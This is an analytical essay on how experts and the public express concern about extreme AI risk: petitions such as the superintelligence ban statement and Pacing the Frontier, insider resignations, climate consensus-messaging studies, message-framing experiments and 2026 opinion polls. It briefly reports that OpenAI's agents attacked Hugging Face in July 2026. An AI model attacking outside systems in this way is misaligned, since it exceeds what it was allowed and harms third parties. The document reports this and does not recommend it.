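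The policy writer Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign". In Zvi's account, Ball thought enforcing it would take a global body with enormous power. He was also troubled by the safety condition, because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped found the institute, replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are much easier to implement.

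Tegmark's reply works as a defence of signing the text, since a public demand can come before a bill. But it doesn't answer Ball's question about enforcement, which somebody would have to settle before a government could act. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised that the safety condition had put Ball off, because he had assumed the drafters included it to win over people like Ball.

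The signatories had little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Zvi lists Susan Rice, who advised President Obama. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the earlier 22-word statement but did not sign this one.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The bill's name resembles the petition's request, but when Sanders announced it, he cited what company leaders had admitted about their own technology.

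### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a statement that many people who reject a ban could sign. Zvi's article includes the full text. The employees wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately "pacing" that progress. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

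Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, signed. He wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. His two decisions show how much a statement's request matters, although other things had also changed between them. AI had advanced for nine months, he had a new employer, and a week before the statement OpenAI had revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

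OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text, and Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Despite the careful choice of "pace" in the text, a headline described the request more bluntly as help with "an AI slowdown plan" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called the statement progress but accused its drafters of "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which a reader may take to mean the recent hacking incidents even if a signatory had human extinction in mind. He would have asked for an option "to stop before automated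 AI research accelerates out of control".

Zvi agreed that Soares's version was truer, but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. He thought the ambiguity was deliberate and the text was about as strong as it could be without losing important names. The drafters could have tested this by showing two versions to a sample of employees. Without such a test, nobody outside knows how many signatories the stronger wording would have lost.

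The ambiguity also means that an employee who puts the chance of extinction at 50% and one worried mainly about cyberattacks could both sign. Their signatures show that they want the option to slow down, but not that they agree on how bad the danger is.

The statement's effect is also unclear. Fortune (2026) linked pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to the concerns behind it, while noting that both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models. But Altman says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause. The breach is the more likely cause, and it probably led more people to sign the statement too.

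| Text | Claim | Request | Signatories | What can be traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI companies are in an uncontrolled race | Stop training above GPT-4 for six months | 31,810 members of the public and experts | Publicity, but no pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI could cause human extinction | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Scientists, heads of companies, public figures | More open discussion, including in China |
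| *Science* paper, May 2024 | People could irreversibly lose control of AI | A third of research budgets for safety, and proof of safety from developers | 25 authors, mostly academics | Similar company promises, some of them older |
| London dialogue, April 2026 | Small groups will soon have state-level cyberattack abilities | Tests before release, DNA screening | Chinese and Western scientists | No government action yet |
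| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence could end in disempowerment or extinction | A ban until experts and the public agree | At least 71,390 members of the public and experts | Perhaps a proposed American ban |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Automated AI research could outrun human control | American support for tools to slow it if necessary | About 1,300 employees of AI companies | Endorsements by OpenAI and Anthropic |

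### What a count of signatures shows

The Future of Life Institute gives two signature totals for the superintelligence statement. The statement's own page lists 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while a page on the institute's website lists 134,015. Even the correct total would be weak evidence of how common the view is, because nobody knows how many people saw the statement and decided not to sign.

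Signatories also select themselves. A campaign that reaches only worried people can collect a huge number of names even if most of the population is unconcerned. People who don't sign may disagree with the claim or the request, or may never have heard of the statement. Finding out how many people are concerned, and why some didn't sign, requires a survey with a known sample, though who chooses to reply can skew surveys too.

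Pacing the Frontier is unusual because outsiders can estimate what share of the eligible people signed. In figures that Zvi reprints, Andrew Trask divided each company's early signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI, 1.9% for Google and DeepMind, and about 4% for the three together. These estimates are rough. A copy of the list from the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) includes people from Google's cloud business, but Trask's total of 10,219 employees is far smaller than Google's whole workforce.

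The same copy lists a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, so not all the signatories are AI researchers. Of the 1,134 people on it, 267 (24%) signed anonymously. Allowing anonymity probably brought in people who feared trouble at work, but readers can't judge the anonymous signatories' expertise.

Four per cent is closer to a minimum than an estimate of the share of employees who are worried. The list kept growing, and Willison (2026) soon counted 1,324 names. The figure also doesn't show how the other 96% would have answered if asked. By comparison, in November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman as chief executive. Their departure would have crippled the company, and the board reinstated him within days. The employees who signed in July 2026 made no threat, and their request went to a government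 that doesn't depend on them.

A list of names is good evidence against the claim that nobody holds a view. After Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading companies signed in May 2023, no one could honestly say that only outsiders worried about extinction. For that purpose, a dozen well-chosen names would have been almost as useful as 30,000. One of Zvi's readers, who sometimes talks to policymakers, says that public signals from credible people give policymakers political cover to act.

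### Insiders who warn the public

CBS News reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of extinction at more than 10%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

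People give warnings about AI extra weight when the speaker has something to lose. Suppose 30% of employees who believe their company is endangering everyone would say so publicly, but only 1% of those who don't believe it would. A public warning is then 30 times as likely from an employee who believes it as from one who doesn't. If employees earned a bonus for giving warnings, perhaps 40% of believers and 20% of the others would give one, and the ratio would fall to two. People who resign usually give up salary and status, so resigning is good evidence of sincerity.

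One resignation is weak evidence of danger, because sincere people can be wrong. Anthropic had about 5,600 employees on LinkedIn in July 2026. If one in a thousand became sincerely but mistakenly convinced each year that disaster was near, five or six people a year would be ready to resign over it. Several warnings would count for more if they were independent, but these people know one another's arguments, and Christiano and Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety together in 2016. Coxon and Hubinger had also signed Pacing the Frontier, so adding their warnings to its list of signatories would count them twice.

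Experts outside the companies were divided. Tegmark told CBS News that if the race to superintelligence continued unrestrained, the chance of losing control in the next few decades was "way above 50%", and Kokotajlo called the situation "insane". But Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that today's systems are nowhere near matching people's general abilities, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected that to take years or decades. Insiders can see unreleased systems that Mitchell and West cannot. But people who worry about extinction may be more likely to join Anthropic, and they then work with colleagues who share that worry.

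An insider's access matters most when he reports something others can verify, such as a failed test or a safeguard that managers removed. Others can't verify Hubinger's 10% in this way. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies asked for protection when they raise concerns about risk. Employees with such protection would risk less by speaking out, so their warnings would be weaker evidence of sincerity, but outsiders would probably learn more facts.

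### Marketing, or a bid for favourable rules?

When the heads of AI companies signed the 22-word statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was "a marketing ploy". Warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful enough to be worth buying. Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that would bankrupt a small competitor, so it may welcome regulation that seems to be against its interests.

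Marketing cannot explain all the warnings. Many signatories are academics with no AI product to sell, and the AI Impacts surveys found similar levels of concern in universities and industry. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science*, called for measures that would cost the companies a great deal, and Russell, a coauthor, demanded "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes" in the press release. Some coauthors did have ties to industry, including Jeff Clune, who advised Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, who joined it after writing the paper.

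The charge is stronger against the companies themselves. In 2023 their leaders signed a one-sentence statement that proposed no policy, and in 2026 two companies endorsed a request for tools that somebody might use later. Their chief executives did not endorse the pause letter or the proposed ban. A company that wanted credit for caution without giving anything up would behave this way. But so would a sincere company that feared losing to less careful rivals, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

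Actions that put a company at risk are better evidence. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators inside the company. Anthropic takes a real risk, one that a marketing campaign would not require, if the evaluators can publish what they find, but the commitment proves little if Anthropic can choose them and edit their reports.

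Musk's signature on the pause letter raises a similar suspicion. He announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, and a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have helped a newcomer catch up. Most of the other signatories did not have AI companies of their own.

Whether a proposed rule favours its supporters depends on its details. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted the heaviest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems and light rules for small, predictable models and academic research. Such rules would mainly affect the largest companies, though a costly licence could also discourage new competitors. Willison quotes Anthropic's call for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which would more obviously help the company. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's output, often to make a cheaper competitor. Anthropic also gives a security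 reason, that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than America's.

A company can profit from a warning that is true. When DuPont supported limits on CFCs, it hoped to sell substitutes, but CFCs really were destroying the ozone layer. Governments could learn of the damage from measurements that did not depend on DuPont. They have fewer independent ways to check what AI companies tell them.

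## Telling the public what experts think

A petition shows that some experts are worried, but its readers have to guess how many others agree. A consensus message is a short statement of what share of experts agree on something. The best-known example is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that people are causing global warming. Psychologists have tested that message on thousands of people, so there is good evidence about its effects. The evidence on consensus messages about AI is thinner, and their writers have no comparable figure to quote.

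### The gateway belief model

Few people can check climate physics themselves, so many assume that if the experts agree, they are probably right. But people often underestimate how much the experts agree. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) proposed the gateway belief model, in which correcting this underestimate sets off a chain of smaller changes.

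Suppose a woman thinks that two-thirds of climate scientists believe people are causing global warming. She reads that the figure is 97% and raises her estimate to 80%. She then becomes slightly more certain that the climate is changing and that people are the cause, and she worries about it more. That worry makes her a little more likely to say that society should act. The message doesn't mention policy, so the model predicts that her support for action will change much less than her estimate of what scientists think.

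Opponents of climate policy had already used the same idea for the opposite purpose. *The gateway belief model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) quotes the political strategist Frank Luntz, who wrote in 2002 that people would change their views on global warming if they thought the science was settled. He therefore advised his readers to keep scientific uncertainty at the centre of the debate.

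The 2015 experiment had 1,104 American participants. Those outside the control group saw one of 11 versions of the message, including plain text, pie charts and metaphors. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points. The researchers also estimated the strength of every link in the chain, with each belief on a scale from 0 to 100. If we multiply the link strengths along each path and add the results, one extra point of perceived agreement produces about 0.04 points of support for action, so the full 12.8 points produce a rise of about half a point out of 100.

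### How much reaches support for action

The 2019 experiment was larger, with 6,301 Americans. The researchers disguised its purpose by adding questions about drunk driving and the Apple Watch, and by telling people they would see a randomly chosen statement from the media. In fact, half of them saw the 97% sentence, while the other half sorted words. Estimates of scientific agreement rose by 16.8 points in the first group and 0.6 in the second. Average support for people doing more to reduce climate change rose by 0.11 on a seven-point scale in the first group and by 0.03 in the second.

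*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) describes a similar experiment with 10,527 people. The table gives the effects from both experiments as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary).

| Outcome | United States, 2019 | 27 countries, 2024 |
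|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that people are the cause | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.88 puts about 81% of the people who saw the message above the control group's average. An effect of 0.09 puts about 54% above it, and an effect of 0.02 puts 51%. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The 27-country study found weak evidence that the message had no direct effect on support.

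The effects in the 27 countries may have been smaller partly because the participants had less to learn. Their average guess before seeing the message was already 85%. Researchers recruited them largely through social media, and 68% had a university degree. *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), a replication in China, was more favourable and concluded that consensus messages help raise support for action there.

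The 27-country study also tested a longer message, which added that 88% of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis. The addition didn't increase worry or support. Participants had already guessed about 84%, so there was little to correct. The researchers also suspect that 88% isn't high enough to convince people, because even a little visible dissent can weaken such a message.

Defenders of consensus messages reply that repeating a sentence takes almost no effort. In a country with 50 million adults, changing the minds of only 1% would mean 500,000 people. This is a fair argument for including the sentence in a leaflet, but it doesn't justify expecting the leaflet to lead to a law.

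### The critics

The law professor Dan Kahan has argued that people often treat their views on contested science as a sign of group membership. A farmer whose friends all reject climate policy may lose some of them if he changes his mind, while being wrong about the atmosphere does him no harm. This gives him a motive to dismiss the 97% figure, or even to trust scientists less after hearing it. Psychologists call this identity-protective reasoning.

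The experiments count against the strongest version of Kahan's argument. In the 2019 experiment, conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals did, partly because they started lower (62% against 76%), and there was no reliable difference in how much the two groups changed their own beliefs. In the 27-country study, people who distrusted climate scientists also corrected their estimates more than people who trusted them. People may find it easier to accept a fact about what scientists think than to give up a political identity. However, people in an experiment read the message without a politician linking it to one political side, and van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that the message persuades less when somebody contests it.

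Kahan also argued that the 2015 message had not significantly changed the beliefs that were supposed to link agreement to support. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, replied that the message had directly changed key beliefs and had influenced support indirectly through them. Two other research teams found no direct effect on support for climate policy.

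The later links have a more basic problem. The researchers decided at random who saw the message, so they can be confident that it changed people's estimates of agreement, but they did not decide at random who became worried. Someone who wants to please the researchers might report both more worry and more support, and the statistical model would then treat the worry as a cause of the support. The 27-country study can't settle this because its researchers didn't measure all the beliefs beforehand.

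Critics also point out that campaigners have publicised the scientific consensus for years, yet public understanding of it has barely improved. Van der Linden and his colleagues answer that most people never heard the message and that misinformation spread at the same time. If they are right, a campaign needs repetition and money as well as a clear message.

### What transfers to AI

The AI Impacts surveys found no agreement close to 97% on the size of the risk. The closest results were that 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, and that at least three-quarters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% or more. If 88% agreement was too low to add anything to the climate message, a figure in the seventies may be even less persuasive.

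A consensus message also works mainly by correcting an underestimate, so before writing one about AI, a campaigner should find out what share of researchers people think are worried. Reading that 51% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more might make someone who had guessed 40% more concerned, but it might make someone who had assumed nearly all of them did less concerned. An honest message could therefore reduce worry, and a campaigner who is trying to inform people should be willing to publish it either way.

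Climate research also suggests that people's estimates of expert agreement can fall when they hear that experts disagree. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* reviews experiments in which this happened after people read claims from sceptical organisations, saw news reports that gave sceptics too much space, or watched a video about a climate conspiracy. *The gateway (mis)belief model* also warns that disinformation can distort what people think scientists believe.

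In these examples, most of the apparent disagreement among experts isn't real, so a campaigner can honestly correct it. AI researchers, however, do disagree about the size of the risk. A news report that quotes one worried researcher and one sceptic may lower a reader's estimate of how much researchers agree, but it may also make that estimate more accurate. Treating every sceptic as a source of misinformation would mislead people about the field. It would be better to explain what researchers disagree about and what they don't, for example that they differ widely on how likely a catastrophe is but most want more safety research.

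### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Many critics share its worry that dramatic speculation draws attention away from biased hiring software, deepfake pornography and other current harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) critically examines each link in the usual argument that AI could cause extinction, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. If those links are weak, time spent on extinction risk is wasted as well as distracting. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to the editorial by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

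Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks makes individuals less concerned about immediate ones. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not style.

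Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they read.

The evidence is against a large distraction effect on individuals, at least immediately after they read a few headlines. One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third, larger experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could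 easily be chance.

However, many critics are more concerned about institutions. A person can worry about two problems more easily than a small regulator can investigate both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments do not show what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. Finding out would require comparing budgets and legislative time before and after extinction became a prominent subject.

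*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the institutional argument. Critics say that talk of extinction increased hype and investment in AI, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it both attracted investors and made more people worry. More investment would not necessarily distract anyone from current harms. The paper takes more seriously a version of the argument in which technology executives could distract from those harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves instead.

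### Which warnings make people want to act

Even if warnings about extinction do no damage, they may be a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

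The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond more to dangers they can relate to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. A forced ranking also doesn't show whether a message changes anyone's mind. A respondent who found all four messages persuasive would still have to call one the least compelling. The researchers are also advocates who want to mobilise the public, though their result is awkward for campaigners who prefer to talk about extinction.

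*extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a British trial that supports the same conclusion. The research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores seem to be relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

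Extinction came last in both studies, but the most effective theme depended on the country and on which themes were tested. The American study did not include environmental harm among its six themes, and its top theme, jobs, did only moderately well in Britain.

Campaigners could recruit people through their concerns about water bills and children's chatbots, then ask them to support rules on the most dangerous AI systems. This could work where one rule serves both purposes, as independent testing might. But residents who oppose a data centre because of its water use may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere, which does nothing to prevent loss of control of AI. The LessWrong post, which recommends starting with nearby harms, acknowledges that its least proven claim is that the rules for those harms overlap with the rules for the most dangerous systems.

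Real incidents may make extreme risks easier to believe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups and dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they react to a script as they hear it. The consultancy had planned to start with people's current concerns about AI and then raise catastrophe. It found that people also needed an example of actual harm before catastrophe seemed plausible, and the July attack on Hugging Face provided one.

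After hearing about the attack, participants mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films. The consultancy had also changed the script to acknowledge that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so it is unclear which change prompted the comparisons. There was also no randomised control group, so we can't tell how much the story changed people's minds. Campaigners who use the story should add that the attack was recoverable, because listeners may otherwise take it as proof of something much worse.

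Longer arguments can have a large effect on people who choose to hear them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a Harvard talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their answers more. The study had no control group, and people surveyed just after such an event may drift back towards their earlier views.

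Experts seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading articles on AI safety, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The experts had not chosen to attend an event about extinction, and many probably already had firmer opinions.

### Stating ranges and probabilities

Words such as "significant" and "unlikely" are poor substitutes for numbers. In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported a study in 24 countries of how people interpret the IPCC's terms for probability. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They interpreted them more accurately when a numerical range appeared beside the words, so "unlikely (less than 33%)" is safer than "unlikely" alone.

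Communicators sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments, published in 2020, on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Telling people about uncertainty reduced their trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers described it in words instead of giving a numerical range. The result may not fully apply to AI forecasts, which are less well established than those statistics, but it doesn't support hiding the forecasts' range.

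Readers can easily misread a range such as "between 1% and 25%", which could mean that one researcher is unsure or that different researchers gave different answers. In the latest AI Impacts survey, this range covers the middle half of respondents' answers. A writer should say so, and should not imply that the true risk must lie between those numbers. A rounded figure is also better than a decimal, because "18.3%" suggests a precision that nobody has.

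A writer should state the outcome and any deadline as precisely as the survey did. A shorter deadline makes a warning more urgent, but people can declare the warning false once the date passes.

In December 2009 Al Gore told the Copenhagen climate summit that, according to some models, there was a 75% chance that the Arctic would be completely free of ice during some summer months within five to seven years. The scientist he cited said it was unclear to him how Gore had arrived at the figure. In September 2016 the Arctic still had more than four million square kilometres of sea ice. Nobody knows how much this mistake reduced public trust, but opponents of climate policy have cited it ever since, even though the ice was shrinking.

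Warnings about unlikely events can look like overclaiming even when they are accurate. If there is a 10% chance of a disaster within ten years, then nine times out of ten the decade will pass without one. Suppose someone thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. After ten years without a disaster, she should still give the higher figure a weight of about 47%. Most people will not do this calculation and may remember a false alarm, so it helps to say at the start that the disaster probably won't happen and that the warning is about the chance that it will.

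### Rewriting a misleading sentence

Consider a sentence that combines several common mistakes: "AI researchers say there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030."

Neither "wipe out humanity" nor "by 2030" matches the question that AI Impacts asked, and "AI researchers say" hides both the people who didn't reply and the wide disagreement among those who did. A version that the survey supports would be:

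About one in ten of the AI researchers contacted for a December 2024 survey replied. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more.

This is too long for a headline. "Surveyed AI researchers take the risk of catastrophe seriously but disagree about its size" would fit, and it avoids misusing the number by leaving it out. A headline writer who wants a number could use the 72% who wanted more safety research, which needs less explanation.

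A longer article should also mention the good outcomes researchers consider possible. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that AI researchers give non-negligible probabilities to extremely good outcomes as well as extremely bad ones. Readers who hear only about the bad ones may wrongly conclude that most of the field expects disaster.

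## Judging whether the public agrees

In September 2026, polls put the share of Americans who wanted to restrain AI development at 48%, 55%, 68% or 77%, depending on the question. Each figure is accurate for its own question, but a politician who wants to rely on public support needs to know which level of support would last once opponents started arguing against restraint.

The public agrees that AI poses extreme risks if a majority says so and that majority holds when pollsters word the question differently. It also helps to check whether the issue matters to people when they vote, because politicians can safely ignore a majority view that nobody votes on.

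### Is there a majority?

The research firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States) for the news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. Respondents could say that AI was already advanced enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because of its benefits. IRTAFAX (2026) reports that 45.1% to 50.8% chose a pause, depending on the country, and 30.6% to 39.8% chose to continue. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany.

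A pause was more popular than carrying on in all six countries, but no country had a clear majority for it. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points, so even in Britain the true figure could be a little under half.

More people saw a danger than wanted a pause. Between 55% and 65% said there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Across the six countries, an average of 12% thought this would almost certainly happen. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the figure was 17% in the United States. The headline overstates the poll's findings, because someone who calls a risk "moderate" may not be terrified of it.

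The largest majorities are for safety rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In the October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That goal is easy to agree with, since few people would want the opposite.

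### Does the majority survive a change of wording?

AP-NORC's 64% is almost the same as Pew's result from seven months earlier. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% answered "too quickly" in February. Pew also let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone chose one, and more people than in Pew's survey said the pace was about right or too slow. Perhaps people who are unsure about AI pick one of those two answers when they have to choose. If so, the 64% is fairly solid, because it doesn't depend on pushing undecided people into it.

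Support for a pause depends more on which options a poll offers. Politico offered only two, so anyone who wanted to slow down without stopping had to pick the closer one. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many of the 48% of US respondents who backed a pause in Politico's poll might therefore have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered it.

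The highest support for anything like a halt comes from a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm that asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. The bill had been announced only the week before, so few voters can have known much about it, and most were reacting to the pollster's description. That description combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so a voter who cared only about superintelligence might have accepted the pause as part of the package. Opponents would describe the bill differently, for example as a gift to China. The poll shows that the idea can appeal to voters, but not that they would keep supporting it through a campaign.

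| American poll | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Too quickly, about right, too slowly, not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause or continue | 48% for a pause |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
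| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose a bill after a description | 68% support, 25% oppose |

People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. These figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two answers are compatible, since AI could have both kinds of outcome, but quoting only one figure could make the public look either frightened or hopeful.

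The same thing happens with policies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. More than a third must have supported both, although development can't pause and continue slowly at the same time. Many respondents were probably expressing a general wish for caution rather than choosing a policy.

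Poll results also depend heavily on which options are offered. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, asked Americans to choose between banning more powerful AI and having no regulation at all. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 48% chose the ban and 18% chose no regulation. When the pollsters offered compulsory safety measures and government approval before release, 73% chose those. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the institute repeated the exercise with other options in June 2026, and that mandatory standards beat every alternative. An advocacy group can choose options that favour its position, but Quinnipiac, which is not an advocacy group, found similarly strong support for standards. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that a survey of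 nine European countries also found that people wanted rules rather than bans.

Support usually falls when a question mentions a drawback. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% of Americans said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar split, eight in ten to two in ten, in a Fox News poll. But few people will say they oppose developing AI safely and responsibly. Politico asked more bluntly whether people would let their own country fall behind for safety. In Canada and Britain, 53% said they would, while almost half of Donald Trump's voters said the United States must not let others overtake it, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

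Answers to questions about extinction vary even more. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. About two-thirds told Politico the risk was at least moderate. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in June. These figures can all be right, because someone who puts the chance at 5% can be very concerned without thinking extinction is likely. Campaigners and sceptics could therefore cite different figures to describe the same people.

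Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* found that voters were somewhat more worried about economic disruption than about loss of control. Supporters of AI regulation therefore include many people whose main concern is fraud, weapons or their jobs.

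At least in the United States, the public agrees across most of these wordings that AI is moving too fast and that companies should have to meet safety standards. There is no similar agreement on a complete halt or on how likely extinction is.

### Does it matter when people vote?

In Jain's poll, a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't name it as one of their two most important issues. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction. Only 6% of all voters put AI in their top two.

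This apparent irrationality has ordinary explanations. Some respondents may have ticked "likely" without much thought. Others may believe it but see no candidate who could do anything about it, while a candidate might do something about rent. A serious issue can also seem distant, as pensions do to people in their twenties.

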